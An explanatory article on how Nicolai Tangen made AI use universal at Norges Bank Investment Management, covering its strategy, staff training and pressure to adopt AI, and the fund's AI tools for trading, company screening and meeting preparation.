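# How Nicolai Tangen made AI use universal at Norway's sovereign wealth fund

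## The fund, its chief executive and the aim he set

Nicolai Tangen is the chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that runs the country's sovereign wealth fund. Since at least 2023 he has pressed all its staff to use artificial intelligence, mainly large language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. In May 2026 he told the Norwegian parliament that all 680 of his employees used AI every day. Like most figures on NBIM's use of AI, this one comes from NBIM itself.

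### The fund and who controls it

The fund's formal name is the Government Pension Fund Global, though Norwegians mostly call it the oil fund. The state made its first deposit in 1996 and has kept adding revenue from oil and gas. NBIM invests the money only abroad to avoid overheating the economy of a country of about five million people. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, reported in *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) that the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026. At more than $2 trillion, it is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026).

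At the end of June 2026, 72.1 percent of the fund was in shares, 25.8 percent in bonds and the small remainder in unlisted property and renewable energy, according to *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026) by Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). The fund owns part of about 7,100 companies and, on average, 1.5 percent of every listed company in the world, according to *The fund* (2017), a web page that NBIM keeps up to date. Older articles tend to give 9,000 companies. The number fell from 8,659 to 7,201 during 2025, mainly because of a change in the index the fund follows, according to NBIM's *Key figures*.

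The Norwegian people own the fund. *Strategy 28*, the plan Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) published for 2026–2028, describes how it is governed. The Ministry of Finance has formal responsibility for the fund and writes its mandate, and material changes to the investment strategy need parliament's support. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund day to day and makes investment decisions independently of the ministry. The bank's Executive Board adopts the strategic plan that NBIM follows.

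The ministry sets a benchmark index of 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds and measures the fund's results against it. The mandate gives NBIM limited room to depart from this index. Expected relative volatility, roughly how far the fund's return is likely to differ from the index's in a typical year, may not exceed 1.25 percentage points. At the end of 2025 it was only 0.37 points.

In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, his opening statement at the 2025 parliamentary hearing, Tangen (2025) explained why keeping the fund close to an index takes a large staff. Companies enter and leave the index all the time. Dividends and oil money, around 800 billion kroner in 2024, keep arriving and must be invested. An investor of this size also pushes prices against itself whenever it buys or sells. About 700 people do the work, in Oslo, London, New York and Singapore.

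### A hedge fund manager with little to pick

Tangen founded the London hedge fund AKO Capital in 2005 and built it into one of the biggest in Europe. He took over NBIM in September 2020 and had a second five-year term by May 2025.

Hedge fund managers make their living by choosing investments, but Tangen has little opportunity to do that at NBIM. Walt's *Fortune* profile, *Nicolai Tangen runs Norway's $1.7 trillion investment fund*, quotes the economist Sony Kapoor, who thinks the head of asset management at the finance ministry is "probably 20 times more powerful" than Tangen. The pensions magazine IPE (2026) reported that, when asked about an AI bubble at the press conference on the 2025 results, Tangen replied that it was very hard to judge and that NBIM could not simply sell out of the AI companies in any case.

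The chief executive of NBIM controls how the staff work, including their training, their tools and what their managers expect of them. Tangen told Walt that "management, organizational development" were among his reasons for wanting the job. That may be part of why he has campaigned most loudly about how people work rather than about anything in the portfolio.

### From "force yourself" to "all-in"

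Accounts differ on whether the campaign began in 2022 or 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so there was very little of that year left in which to campaign. What NBIM did have by then was some groundwork. It had moved to a cloud-based IT platform in 2018, and Tangen has since credited that move, along with years of cleaning and structuring data, for what NBIM can now do with AI. (The groundwork was not complete. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 25 close out report* lists the final move off the old data platform among the achievements of 2023–2025.)

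The dated record starts in June 2023, when Thier (2023), in *The CEO who manages one of the world's biggest sovereign wealth funds*, reported an interview in which Tangen told business leaders that "you need to force yourself" to use AI. He said older people without experience should get "some of the young guys" to help them, because the technology had somewhat upended the value of seniority. He compared the moment to being on Apollo 11, exciting but also a bit scary. He also named a productivity target for NBIM for the next 12 months. *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) also dates his productivity goal to 2023. In August 2023, NBIM began a pilot to cut its trading costs, partly with AI. Over the three years to 2025, it also wrote an AI strategy, set up a dedicated AI team and trained every employee in AI.

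In 2023 Tangen wanted managers to make a habit of using AI, and he had a numerical target for the firm. By 2025 he was also comparing NBIM with the rest of the industry. He told parliament's finance committee on 13 May that in technology and AI "we aim to be at the forefront of the financial industry". That August, at Norway's annual political gathering, Arendalsuka, he described himself as a wasp who keeps irritating his staff about AI. Birgitte Bryne, NBIM's chief technology and operating officer, was on stage with him and called him a "tornado" instead. According to *Attacking on all sides*, an account of the event on the investment site Top1000funds, he repeats "it's AI that counts" every time he gets hold of a microphone. In a Bloomberg interview relayed in Novyny.LIVE's *How Norway has changed the financial world with AI*, he also tied AI use to promotion and jobs.

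Towards the end of 2025 the Executive Board adopted Strategy 28, which includes the sentence "We are all-in on AI". This made the chief executive's campaign part of the institution's plan. In his letter for the annual report, dated 27 February 2026, Tangen wrote of "continuing to be among the leaders in finance" in the use of technology, particularly AI. Nine months earlier he had described being at the forefront as an aim, but he now presented it as something NBIM had already achieved. He cited no ranking or comparison with other investors.

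Tangen (2026) made the broadest statement at the next hearing, on 5 May 2026, recorded in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, where he called artificial intelligence "the most important development taking place in the world today". He told the committee that the chief executives he meets use the phrase "red alert", and that he did not think Norway had truly taken in what this means. A month later he had advice for other companies' boards. The headline of Puls Biznesu's *Szef największego funduszu świata o rewolucji AI* (2026), a Polish reprint of an interview with the Danish newspaper *Børsen*, is that a company should find a new chief executive if the current one has not understood what the technology can do.

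At the 2026 hearing Tangen took care to separate NBIM's own use of AI from the fund's investments in the companies that sell it. Over five years the fund earned 1,614 billion kroner from the seven largest American technology companies, and at the end of 2025 its ten largest holdings, seven of them US technology firms, made up 21.3 percent of its shares. These investments are not evidence for the internal programme, because a fund that stays close to an index would own Nvidia whether or not its staff used AI. But they do mean that Tangen talks about AI as the head of a fund that is both a customer of the industry and one of its largest shareholders.

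### What NBIM committed itself to

The overriding goal of Strategy 28 is the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable level of risk, and all its plans for AI serve that goal. Its most concrete promise is to "cut manual processes in half" so that people can spend their time generating returns. This is hard to check from outside because NBIM does not define a manual process in the plan or give a starting count. NBIM can hardly mean trade processing, since it has already automated 98 percent of the 49 million transactions it handles each year. Property and infrastructure seem more likely, since the plan singles them out as areas where AI tools should "reduce manual burdens" and lower the risk of errors. Some of the reduction may not require AI, because NBIM also intends to stop activities that people continue out of habit.

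NBIM also wants to set up "digital colleagues" for routine tasks. The usual term is AI agent, a language model that uses tools and data to carry out a task of several steps instead of only answering a question. Bryne had described the idea at Arendalsuka as being "like an extra employee that is digital". NBIM later wants to advance to systems that carry out complex analytical tasks and provide insights for decisions.

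The plan makes AI and technology "core competencies for all roles", which includes lawyers and communications staff as well as engineers and traders. NBIM promises to retrain its existing staff, keep recruiting technologists, and build learning programmes that use AI to adapt to each employee and give feedback as they learn. It also says that AI will not replace its people, but that "those who use AI will outperform those who do not".

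The last commitment limits the role of AI: "Technology will augment our judgment, not replace it." In the investment chapters, this mostly means using AI to help portfolio managers. For example, NBIM wants to use it to counter behavioural biases and to bring information about governance and sustainability into investment decisions. It also wants language models to help with forensic accounting, which means examining company accounts for signs of trouble, so that the fund can hold less of the companies it expects to do badly.

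The line between augmenting and replacing is less clear elsewhere. NBIM plans to run more of its trading through automated algorithms, and it hopes to find patterns in its data "that human analysis cannot detect". A portfolio manager who receives such a tip cannot verify it by redoing the analysis. She can trust it or ignore it, and if she usually trusts it, much of the judgment has moved to the machine, whatever NBIM intends. NBIM promises "clear guardrails" and a stronger capacity to manage risks specific to AI, but it does not specify in the plan what these will be.

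### Why Tangen wants it

The reason people at NBIM most often give for using AI is the fund's size relative to its staff. *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge* (2025), a report from an investors' symposium at Stanford, says NBIM manages about $3 billion for each member of staff. Thomas Larsen, who leads the team that oversees NBIM's external fund managers, told the symposium that "we don't want to be more people". His team has seven portfolio managers, each of whom can spend up to a quarter of the year visiting the firms that invest on NBIM's behalf. AI can do the preliminary reading of those firms' reports and performance data.

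The number of companies the fund holds is a better measure of its workload than the three billion dollars it manages per employee, because buying twice as many shares in the same company does not take twice as many people, especially in a fund that follows an index. With 680 employees and some 7,100 holdings, the fund has about ten companies for every employee, including those whose jobs do not involve following companies. Nobody could follow that many closely by reading, let alone in all the languages in which news about them appears. The shortage of staff is partly a choice. Tangen told parliament in May 2025, after several years of hiring, that he expected no further growth in staff numbers and would look to technology for efficiency instead.

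He says the aim is not to shrink the staff either. "We are not doing this to somehow save money, or fire people," he said at Arendalsuka; the idea was to achieve much more with the same resources. When he listed lower costs among the benefits of AI in parliament the following May, he was referring to trading costs rather than wages. His examples of what the staff gain were portfolio managers analysing more data, lawyers getting through cases faster, and more meetings with companies.

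His other reason is the competition. Companies that are not involved with AI now are falling behind, he said at Arendalsuka, and will "never get back on the offensive". In parliament he had put the same thought more hopefully, as an "enormous advantage" that NBIM would have from adopting the technology early. This is a forecast, and Tangen was candid about how little it rests on. In the sentence just before, he conceded that "we still know little" about how the AI race will affect finance. (His annual report letter mentions a yearly cabin trip on which he and his friends predict the year ahead. Last time, 80 percent of it turned out wrong.)

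The language model that NBIM uses most visibly is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Adopting it early probably gives NBIM only a short-lived advantage, because rival funds can buy access to it too. Tangen attributes NBIM's progress to things that take competitors longer to copy, above all the years of work on its data. A competitor would also need time to get all its staff using the tools, including those who would rather not.

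## Requiring AI use and training staff for it

Tangen described how NBIM got everyone to use AI: "you basically just bombard the organization with information and pressure". He was speaking in Feedforward's *AI Madness* (2025), an episode of a podcast for people introducing AI at large companies. Much of the pressure came from Tangen, who told the host that a company needs "a total maniac at the top", referring to himself. NBIM provided the information through compulsory training, events and specially trained colleagues, and gave everyone tools to practise on.

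### The warning about promotion

Tangen both encouraged and warned his staff. At an all-staff meeting, he once told them that the AI ship was sailing and they should "get on board or find a new place to work". Larsen, the portfolio manager, recalled the line at the Stanford symposium covered in *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge*.

In May 2025 Tangen made the warning public. He told Bloomberg that using AI "isn't voluntary" and that people who don't use it "will never be promoted" and "won't get a job", in quotes relayed by Novyny.LIVE. The last phrase is ambiguous, but Argaam's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO* (2025), a summary of the same interview, interprets it to mean that NBIM might not hire such people. That fits what Tangen later told Feedforward, that everyone NBIM hires should be at ease with computers and ideally know some physics and maths, though they needn't be able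 to code.

He put it more mildly later in the year. At Arendalsuka in August he said that people who avoid AI will in the long run lose their jobs to someone who uses it. In November he told Feedforward that "you don't want to make it a threatening thing", and then made roughly the same threat again. But he also gave a reason. If one employee produces twice as much as another, he asked, who do you think will be promoted? On this version AI use is not really a condition of promotion. Output is, and Tangen takes it for granted that people who avoid AI will produce less. (He added that the work has to be outstanding, with a person checking it.)

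NBIM does not seem to have turned the warning into a written rule. Its account of 2023–2025 describes mandatory AI training and a new performance management process for all employees, but does not mention any link between AI use and promotion. Strategy 28 comes closer by making AI a core competency for every role, which would give a manager grounds to consider it in an appraisal. When Feedforward's host asked whether the link to careers was explicit, Tangen said NBIM tells people so all the time.

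No one is known to have been dismissed for refusing to use AI, either. Tangen said nobody had left over it, and staff turnover stayed between about 4 and 7 percent a year in 2023–2025. Managers may still have passed some people over, and some may have left and given other reasons.

A strict rule would also be awkward to enforce. Tangen told Feedforward that European privacy law stops NBIM from measuring how people work at their keyboards, though it can see how much Claude is used. A rule that only required people to use AI would be easy to satisfy, since asking Claude to tidy up one email a day would be enough.

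The rewards are easier to document. Tangen said that people who use AI well are promoted faster, and that NBIM publicises their work at town halls and on its internal social network and sends them to lecture at universities and other organisations.

### Who resisted

Tangen told Bloomberg that 10–20 percent of employees had resisted at first, and that this was his biggest surprise. On a staff of about 670, that would be roughly 70 to 130 people. In November 2025 he said that a quarter of the staff were moving early and that NBIM was now concentrating on the middle half. He didn't really know what the last quarter were doing, but he was sure they would move too. Both estimates sound like guesses, and they are hard to compare because a person can be slow to adopt AI without objecting to it.

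Tangen is the only source for most of this. He told Bloomberg that people don't want change, and he told Feedforward that even if you do something completely right, 10 percent will hate you for it. He did not say what the objections were, and some may have had a better basis than a dislike of change. *Nicolai Tangen vinner lederpris* (Stokke, 2026) links to the results of a survey of developers about AI at work by the Norwegian technology site kode24. Half were no happier with AI, and many reported more work pressure and feeling forced to use it. The survey covered Norwegian developers in general rather than NBIM's staff, but it suggests that people who know the tools well can dislike having them imposed.

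Tangen is still blunt about people who refuse to use AI. In March 2026 he told kode24 that they are basically "tjukk i huet", or thick-headed. The remark made him a finalist for a humanist youth organisation's anti-prize, but the prize went to a municipality that had made a mistake with AI. In November 2026 the IT company Atea named him digitalisation leader of the year and praised him for being the maniac he says every organisation needs. Atea sells IT to Norwegian organisations, so it has a commercial interest in praising a chief executive who tells them to buy more. When Tangen accepted the award, he credited NBIM's culture, with its good tools, training and room to try and fail, and didn't mention the pressure to use AI.

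### Seven half-hours and a hackathon

NBIM made AI training compulsory because Tangen thinks the people who need it most are the ones who least want to do it.

The first course took three and a half hours, split into seven half-hour modules that went from the basics to advanced use. NBIM developed it with some help from an outside consultant. Employees got a QR code at the end of each module, which let NBIM see that they had completed it. Bryne, who is in charge of NBIM's technology, said at Arendalsuka that the course gave all employees enough knowledge to follow what she and her colleagues were talking about, and that AI stopped being "scary".

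Tangen's evidence that the modules worked is a graph of employees' use of Claude. He told Feedforward that use went up after each session, so the graph looked like a staircase. He gave no numbers, and other things were increasing use at the same time, including better models and his own campaign. Still, if he described the graph correctly, use stayed up after each session instead of falling back once people had tried Claude for a day.

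By November 2025, NBIM had started on a second course with two tracks, one for less technical employees and one for what Tangen called the "super super pros". The course includes Cursor, a program for writing code with the help of a language model.

An employee who has learned what a language model does from a training module may well give up if she tries it on her own work and gets a useless answer. Bryne said that staff often need three attempts to get past such problems, according to *Attacking on all sides*. At the hackathon, NBIM gathered the employees of all its offices in small groups and asked them to solve specific tasks using AI, with a technician on hand to help when the first attempt failed.

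NBIM has also held technology days and informal talks over coffee, so staff keep hearing about AI between courses. AI was one of four themes at NBIM's latest biennial leader summit, and NBIM then shared the content with all employees.

### Ambassadors and the central team

A chief executive can tell the legal department to use AI, but he is unlikely to know which parts of a lawyer's work it could improve. NBIM addresses this with AI ambassadors, employees who promote AI in their own departments alongside their normal jobs. According to Oscar Hjelde, an AI engineer at NBIM whose account King reports, the ambassadors come from departments such as legal, get specialised training from partners including Anthropic, and are supposed to find and introduce uses that suit their department. Tangen said that large technology companies train them every week.

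The network grew quickly. Bryne counted 40 ambassadors in August 2025, Tangen said there were 50 in the podcast released that November, and NBIM reported 71 for the end of the year, or about one employee in ten.

NBIM also has a central team that works only on AI. Tangen said it coordinates projects across the firm so that a good solution in one department reaches the others. He has a dashboard that shows which departments and projects NBIM's developers are spending their time on, with a separate view for AI. Hjelde said the team's engineers also act as internal consultants, join business units temporarily for high-priority projects, and build a common platform on which other teams can make their own AI tools. The team was still growing in spring 2025, when NBIM advertised for "yet another" engineer in *AI and ML Engineer* (2025).

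By October 2026 the team had ten members, about one for every 68 employees. A team that size can build a few large systems, but it cannot give in-person help to every portfolio manager in an office such as Singapore who wants to use AI to summarise a broker report. The ambassadors and the common platform are therefore important to the programme.

### Tools for everyone first

NBIM gave the whole organisation general tools before it concentrated on specialised ones. Hjelde calls the first phase "democratization" and compares it to picking low-hanging fruit. Everyone got Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Everyone also has Claude, and by August 2025 NBIM had launched a chatbot for people who can't code. In the second phase, "identification", NBIM chose more complex and valuable projects and assigned dedicated teams to them.

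Coding tools can be useful to lawyers and portfolio managers because an employee can now describe a small program in ordinary language and have the model write it, a practice known as vibe coding. NBIM has set up an internal portal with guidance for everyone from "vibe-coders" to professional developers, and at least two people check all code by hand, according to Novyny.LIVE's account of the Bloomberg interview. Tangen told Feedforward that he doesn't use Cursor himself.

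There is a good case for giving everyone a general tool before building specialized ones. At the start, a central team can only guess which of several hundred people's tasks deserve a purpose-built system. Once people have the general tool, the team can see what they try to do with it and where it falls short. Bryne said that NBIM tracks which tools employees use and asks them what has helped. The drawbacks are that NBIM pays for tools some people barely use and that much of the early use is bound to be trivial.

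NBIM could not have done this without its compliance department, which checks that it follows laws and internal rules. Compliance is the one group Tangen cannot order to cooperate. He told Feedforward that nobody, including the chief executive, can overrule it, and he called AI the first case he had seen where compliance could "kill a business". He thinks compliance staff mostly block what they don't understand. At Stanford, Larsen therefore advised companies to bring in early everyone who can say no, show them how the technology works, and make sure they can discuss it intelligently themselves.

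Tangen said NBIM's contact with Anthropic gives it a glimpse of what is coming, so that compliance can prepare before a new model is released. NBIM can move fast with other suppliers too. Hjelde said that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, NBIM made it available to all employees, in a secure form, that evening.

NBIM's rules for using AI are less clear from outside. Novyny.LIVE reports that NBIM does not allow confidential information or personal data in the models. Yet Larsen said, also in 2025, that Claude was connected to a database of daily trading data for every external manager NBIM has used since 1998, which is almost certainly confidential. Perhaps the ban covers only some tools, or NBIM relaxed it once it had a setup it trusted.

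### How juniors will learn

Larsen himself raised the most serious worry about the programme, telling the Stanford symposium that he was at risk of destroying his "own pipeline of talent". Much of what he now asks AI to do, he said, is exactly what portfolio managers asked him to do when he joined as an analyst 12 years earlier. He can ask AI his questions at two in the morning or from an airport in Singapore, without waiting for an analyst to wake up. But analysts used to learn by making mistakes in their first couple of years, and he wondered how the next generation of decision-makers would develop without that chance.

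Tangen sees the same change as good news for the young. He told Feedforward that graduates used to need three years of training before they were useful, and now they are "in production within 45 minutes". He and Larsen can both be right. A graduate with Claude can produce a decent company summary on her first morning, but she may not yet be able to tell when it is wrong. Graduates used to spend part of those three years learning to do that.

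NBIM has not worked out an answer, and Larsen said only that he and his colleagues were thinking a lot about it. Some of its programmes could help. New graduates rotate through three placements, and NBIM has set up an Investment Academy and a mentoring scheme for junior investment staff. It designed the mentoring to give juniors the confidence to think long-term and go against the consensus, not to replace the routine work that AI now does. NBIM has plenty of candidates with whom to try different approaches, since applications for summer internships rose from 888 in 2022 to 4,347 in 2024. But it will take years to find out whether people who started with AI make good portfolio managers, and NBIM will have hired several classes of them by then.

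### Ten men

During a talk at NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, in autumn 2026, Tangen showed a mostly male audience of students a slide of the AI team, which consisted of ten men. He said the gender balance was the only thing not quite perfect about the team, so he would move on quickly, and the audience laughed. He later told the newspaper E24 that the situation was "kleint" (awkward) and that it had been very hard to find skilled women for the team. He pointed out that the share of women at NBIM as a whole had risen from 25 to 35 percent.

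*Oda-sjef kritisk til kvinnemangel i Oljefondets KI-team* (Rognsvåg, 2026) reports that Kine Dahl, who heads the Oda network for women in technology, found his explanation too simple. Most of Oda's 12,936 members are women in technology, and many members work with AI. In her experience, women often don't apply for a job unless someone encourages them or they can picture themselves in the team, and employers can influence both. She offered to help NBIM find candidates. She also praised Tangen, who received Oda's prize in 2022, for raising the share of women in the rest of the organisation.

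When NBIM advertised a post in the team in January, 119 people applied, of whom 104 were men, 12 were women and three did not state their gender, according to NBIM figures in Digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026). Line Aaltvedt, NBIM's head of communications, said the fund was not satisfied with the share of women and would have liked more female applicants. She added that it recruits for the team through its ordinary process.

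These figures partly support Tangen. If a tenth of the applicants for every post had been women, and NBIM had picked without regard to gender, it would still have chosen ten men about a third of the time. So the all-male team is weak evidence of bias in the selection. But Dahl's complaint was mainly about who applies, and the figures support her on that, because an ordinary recruitment process that attracts 12 women and 104 men will keep producing teams like this one.

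Norges Bank wants women to make up at least 40 percent of its staff and, in the long term, of its senior managers and specialists too. *We want more women in finance* names Tangen as the person in charge of this work at NBIM. According to the same page, women held 22 percent of specialised positions at the end of 2024, so the AI team is an extreme case of a wider shortage of women.

### Fear for jobs

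Semafor's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund turns to AI* (2025) reported in mid-May that the fund would scale back hiring because of AI. Tangen gave his warning to Bloomberg later that month, and a nervous employee could easily have connected the two.

Tangen says NBIM plans no layoffs, and he advises other companies against making job cuts the goal of using AI. In Reuters' March 2026 article *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*, he told leaders not to set explicit targets for job cuts, because "you will just create a lot of resistance". He would set targets for sales, profits or efficiency instead. In an interview reported in RTÉ's *Norway wealth fund CEO warns just using AI for job cuts risks backlash*, he said that people are not stupid and have no incentive to adopt a tool that will make them unemployed. He also worried about a "total backlash" in society against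 a technology he considers very positive.

This is consistent with Tangen's warning to staff to get on board or leave. If a company uses AI to cut jobs, an employee protects herself by keeping it away from her work, whereas under Tangen's warning she protects herself by learning to use it. Both approaches rely on fear, but only Tangen's makes people want the training. It works only as long as employees believe that using AI well will protect their jobs, so a single round of AI layoffs at NBIM would probably do a lot of damage.

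Tangen has not always kept the two separate. He told Feedforward that when NBIM's board brought up its IT costs of about $140,000 per employee, he replied that the money was "instead of people", and that without the technology NBIM would need twice as many. In this argument, the technology replaces people NBIM never hired, so it affects job applicants more than current staff.

Tangen expects the total number of jobs to stay steady, with fewer in administration and more in investment. That is limited comfort to back-office staff if the new jobs require skills they don't have. NBIM has promised to retrain its existing staff, but seven half-hour sessions on AI won't prepare an administrator to work as an investor.

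## Building AI tools for investing and operations

Much of NBIM's groundwork for AI went into storing its own information where software could search it. Anyone can upload a company's annual report to Claude and get a summary, but a portfolio manager who wants to know whether the report fits what the company's chief executive told NBIM two years ago also needs NBIM's notes from that meeting.

### Data first

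Tangen credits NBIM's progress to its long move to the cloud. For part of that move, NBIM paid for two data warehouses, which are central databases that gather information from many separate systems, until it left the old one. The work still isn't finished. In Strategy 28, NBIM promises to store "all relevant knowledge" as structured data, which would presumably include a lot that is now in documents and people's heads.

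NBIM buys its language models but prefers to build the tools around them itself. It developed its own investment platform, Polaris, for managing shares and bonds, and more than 300 employees contribute directly to IT development. *Attacking on all sides* reports that Hjelde called this approach "baking the cake internally" at Arendalsuka and said it makes new technology easier to introduce. King reports that at a 2026 conference in Singapore, Hjelde also recommended small development teams and building for the models of the future. Building for future models makes sense when models improve this fast, because a team may spend a year working around a weakness that the next model doesn't have.

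Many of the people building tools are not developers. Stian Kirkeberg, NBIM's head of machine learning and AI, told a seminar in March 2026 that around half of the 700 employees code their own AI tools with Claude. Employees mostly use these tools to gather information for decisions, but Reuters also mentions one that simulates a contract negotiation. Some useful tasks need hardly any code. When someone sends Larsen a snapshot of an external manager's portfolio, he drops it into Claude, which is connected to NBIM's trading records, and sees what his other portfolios in the same market did at the time.

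When an employee who built their own tool changes jobs, there may be nobody left who knows how it works or can tell when it stops giving correct results. With some 350 people writing code, NBIM will have many tools with this problem.

### Trading slowly

NBIM's best-documented use of AI is in trading, where the fund's size is a disadvantage. Suppose sellers are offering 10,000 shares in a company at 100 kroner, another 10,000 at 101 and another 10,000 at 102. A buyer who wants 5,000 shares pays 100 kroner each, but one who wants 30,000 has to buy all three batches and pays an average of 101. Other traders also see the price rising, guess that a large investor is buying, and raise their own prices. The reverse happens when a large investor sells.

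The usual remedy is to split the order and buy over several days, so that new sellers have time to turn up. But waiting is risky too, because the price may rise for some unrelated reason. So a trader has to decide which shares to buy now and which can wait.

NBIM was using AI for this before the pilot that Tangen describes. Business Insider's *How one of the biggest investors in the world uses AI* (2023) recounts a video in which Jon Egil Strand, a portfolio manager whose team invests the money flowing into the fund, said the team had asked itself whether it was good at its job and concluded that it wasn't. NBIM then built a tool that scores every share in the portfolio as a short-term holding, using inputs that include valuation, profit margins, revenue, trading volume and volatility. Strand's team was going to buy a bit of everything anyway, so it used the scores to choose the order. It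 bought the best-scoring shares first and the worst-scoring ones later, and took its time over those in the middle, where timing mattered least. Strand said NBIM uses AI to slow down, unlike hedge funds, which use it to speed up.

The pilot began in August 2023. Tangen told parliament in 2025 that it uses AI to predict changes in the benchmark index. When a company joins an index, every fund that follows the index needs its shares at about the same time, and the price tends to jump. If NBIM can predict the change, it can buy earlier and more gradually. If the prediction is wrong, it ends up with shares it didn't need and has to pay to sell them.

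NBIM has also built a model that predicts which shares NBIM itself will trade heavily. This is useful because it has many portfolios, and one manager may be selling what another is about to buy. In Top1000funds' *How NBIM spots portfolio managers' biases using AI*, Sumer Dewan, co-head of equity trading, said that if NBIM can predict both orders, it can match them internally "cost free" instead of paying to trade in the market twice. NBIM also uses AI models to plan how to reinvest dividends.

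Traders still have "tremendous discretion" over how all this is carried out, Dewan said. NBIM's cheaper trading is also partly due to better relationships with brokers and more block trades, in which a large number of shares changes hands in one negotiated deal. NBIM has fully automated its trading in parts of the bond market, and its *A fund for future generations* sets out plans to automate more trading in all low-cost markets. Automated trading need not involve AI, since a few fixed rules are enough to send a small, routine order to the market.

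### Looking for bad apples

NBIM monitors the companies it invests in for problems that could hurt their value, such as corruption or forced labour. Commercial data providers have thin coverage of small companies in emerging markets, where a scandal may be reported only in a local newspaper, and NBIM's staff could never have read all those newspapers.

Language models have made it feasible for NBIM to follow news about its companies in many languages. Tangen said in 2025 that the fund was collecting company news in more than 16 languages and organising it for analysis, and that an overview that used to take days now took ten minutes. A year later he said it could monitor all its companies in most of the world's languages at any time. He didn't say how good the overviews are, and their quality probably varies by language, since language models tend to do better in languages with more training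 text.

A newer AI agent, nicknamed the "bad apples project", searches the whole portfolio for risks. According to King, it uses data from vendors, news, government filings and local media to look for problems such as supply-chain disruption and damage to a company's reputation. It gives human analysts a list of possible problems to investigate.

In 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) began using a language model to check companies new to its equity portfolio, according to its responsible investment report for that year. The model searches public information about each company on the day it enters the portfolio, and staff receive an assessment within 24 hours of the investment. NBIM says that "in multiple instances" it sold such companies before the wider market reacted. It doesn't name the companies or estimate the losses it avoided, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened.

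### One company through the screening

Suppose an electronic components maker lists its shares on a Southeast Asian stock exchange. The company is hypothetical, but NBIM follows the steps in this example.

If NBIM is considering buying shares in a company's initial offering, it screens the company for governance and sustainability risks before the listing. If it doesn't take part, it next checks the company when the index provider announces that the company will join the index. These announcements come four times a year, and NBIM must screen the newcomers before they enter the portfolio, as RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* explains. Its risk and investment teams study each company's business model and can decide not to invest. In 2025 they analysed 423 companies at this stage and rejected 17.

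These checks can catch serious problems without the new language-model screening. In 2024 NBIM found signs of false accounts, tax evasion and money laundering at a small producer of agricultural commodities that was joining the index. It didn't buy the shares, and it calculates that this left the fund 52 million kroner better off in 2025 than if it had owned them. NBIM does not credit AI in this case, and the first-day check did not exist yet.

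The component maker passes, and the fund buys its first shares. That day the language model searches for public information about the company and finds two articles in a local newspaper reporting that recruiters confiscated migrant workers' passports at one of its factories. This is a common sign of forced labour, so the system searches further and writes a summary with the context. A risk analyst receives the summary within 24 hours of the purchase.

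She now has to check whether it is true. The factory may belong to another company with a similar name, or the company may have dismissed the recruiters years ago. If the problem is real and current, she and her colleagues consider whether it could hurt the company financially, for instance by driving away customers. NBIM can then keep the shares, raise the matter with the company or sell. In 2025, its monitoring led it to sell or avoid 58 companies and to start or continue talks with 73. It can also reverse earlier divestments, as it did with 14 that year.

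When a company is about to join the index, the fund has time to run the language model before buying the shares, which could save the cost of buying them and then selling them again. But the fund also buys shares not named in any index announcement, some of them through external managers who invest mainly in emerging markets and small companies. A check on the first day is probably most useful for these purchases.

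A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can only find what somebody has published. In countries where journalists can't report on powerful companies, a company with a terrible record may have a clean file. After the first-day search, NBIM screens the portfolio again every quarter and follows the news daily. In 2025 the quarterly check led to one sale from 695 companies analysed, while daily monitoring led to 18 from 200. The comparison favours daily monitoring, because companies usually get into the news when something has already gone wrong, but it suggests why NBIM wants to read more news.

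Judging whether a sale was right can take years. In 2018 NBIM sold its shares in a steel producer with a poor safety record. The shares matched or slightly beat the market for the first few years, then fell behind. By 2025 NBIM estimated that selling had gained it 115 million kroner, but anyone judging the decision after three years might well have called it a mistake.

### Preparing for 3,200 meetings

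NBIM's portfolio managers hold about 3,200 meetings a year with company executives and typically spend three hours preparing for each. That adds up to about 9,600 hours, or the working year of five or six people. The Company Meeting Assistant and Simulation does part of this preparation. It gathers material from NBIM's investment papers, notes from earlier meetings and recent news about the company, and drafts an agenda. Hjelde said it saves a significant portion of the three hours, but King's account gives no figure.

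The portfolio manager still decides what to ask. This tool benefits most directly from the years of work on data, because it relies on NBIM's own notes. It also carries little risk, since a bad question in a draft agenda is easy to delete, though it is harder to notice that a good one is missing. Reading old notes is valuable partly because a manager spots things she wasn't looking for, and that may happen less often when the tool drafts the agenda for her.

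### Scoring the portfolio managers

The Investment Simulator analyses NBIM's own investors, whereas the other tools analyse companies and markets. It uses the record of orders a portfolio manager has placed to score the manager's behaviour. It can detect, for example, a manager who holds on to losing shares for too long, hoping they will recover, and sells winners too early. Dewan wouldn't say exactly what the score measures, but he listed timing, position size and responses to events among its dimensions. Traders and index managers have a separate version because they work on shorter time horizons.

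The simulator can also give managers advice based on the score. According to *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge*, Larsen told the Stanford symposium that managers who time their trades well are advised to "swing bigger", while those who tend to lose value by trading get the opposite advice. NBIM can also see whether external managers make money when they bet against the consensus, or when they trade before rather than after a company reports its earnings. It showed the analysis to ten of these managers, and all of them wanted two hours with the team that built it. They may have been fascinated, but they probably also would not have told such a large client that they weren't interested.

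By the end of 2025 the simulator supported decisions in 159 equity portfolios. It also shows managers the estimated trading cost when they place an order. Dewan wants it to give advice in real time instead of only afterwards, so that when an order reaches his desk he can get a behavioural analysis of the sender and a recommendation on how to trade.

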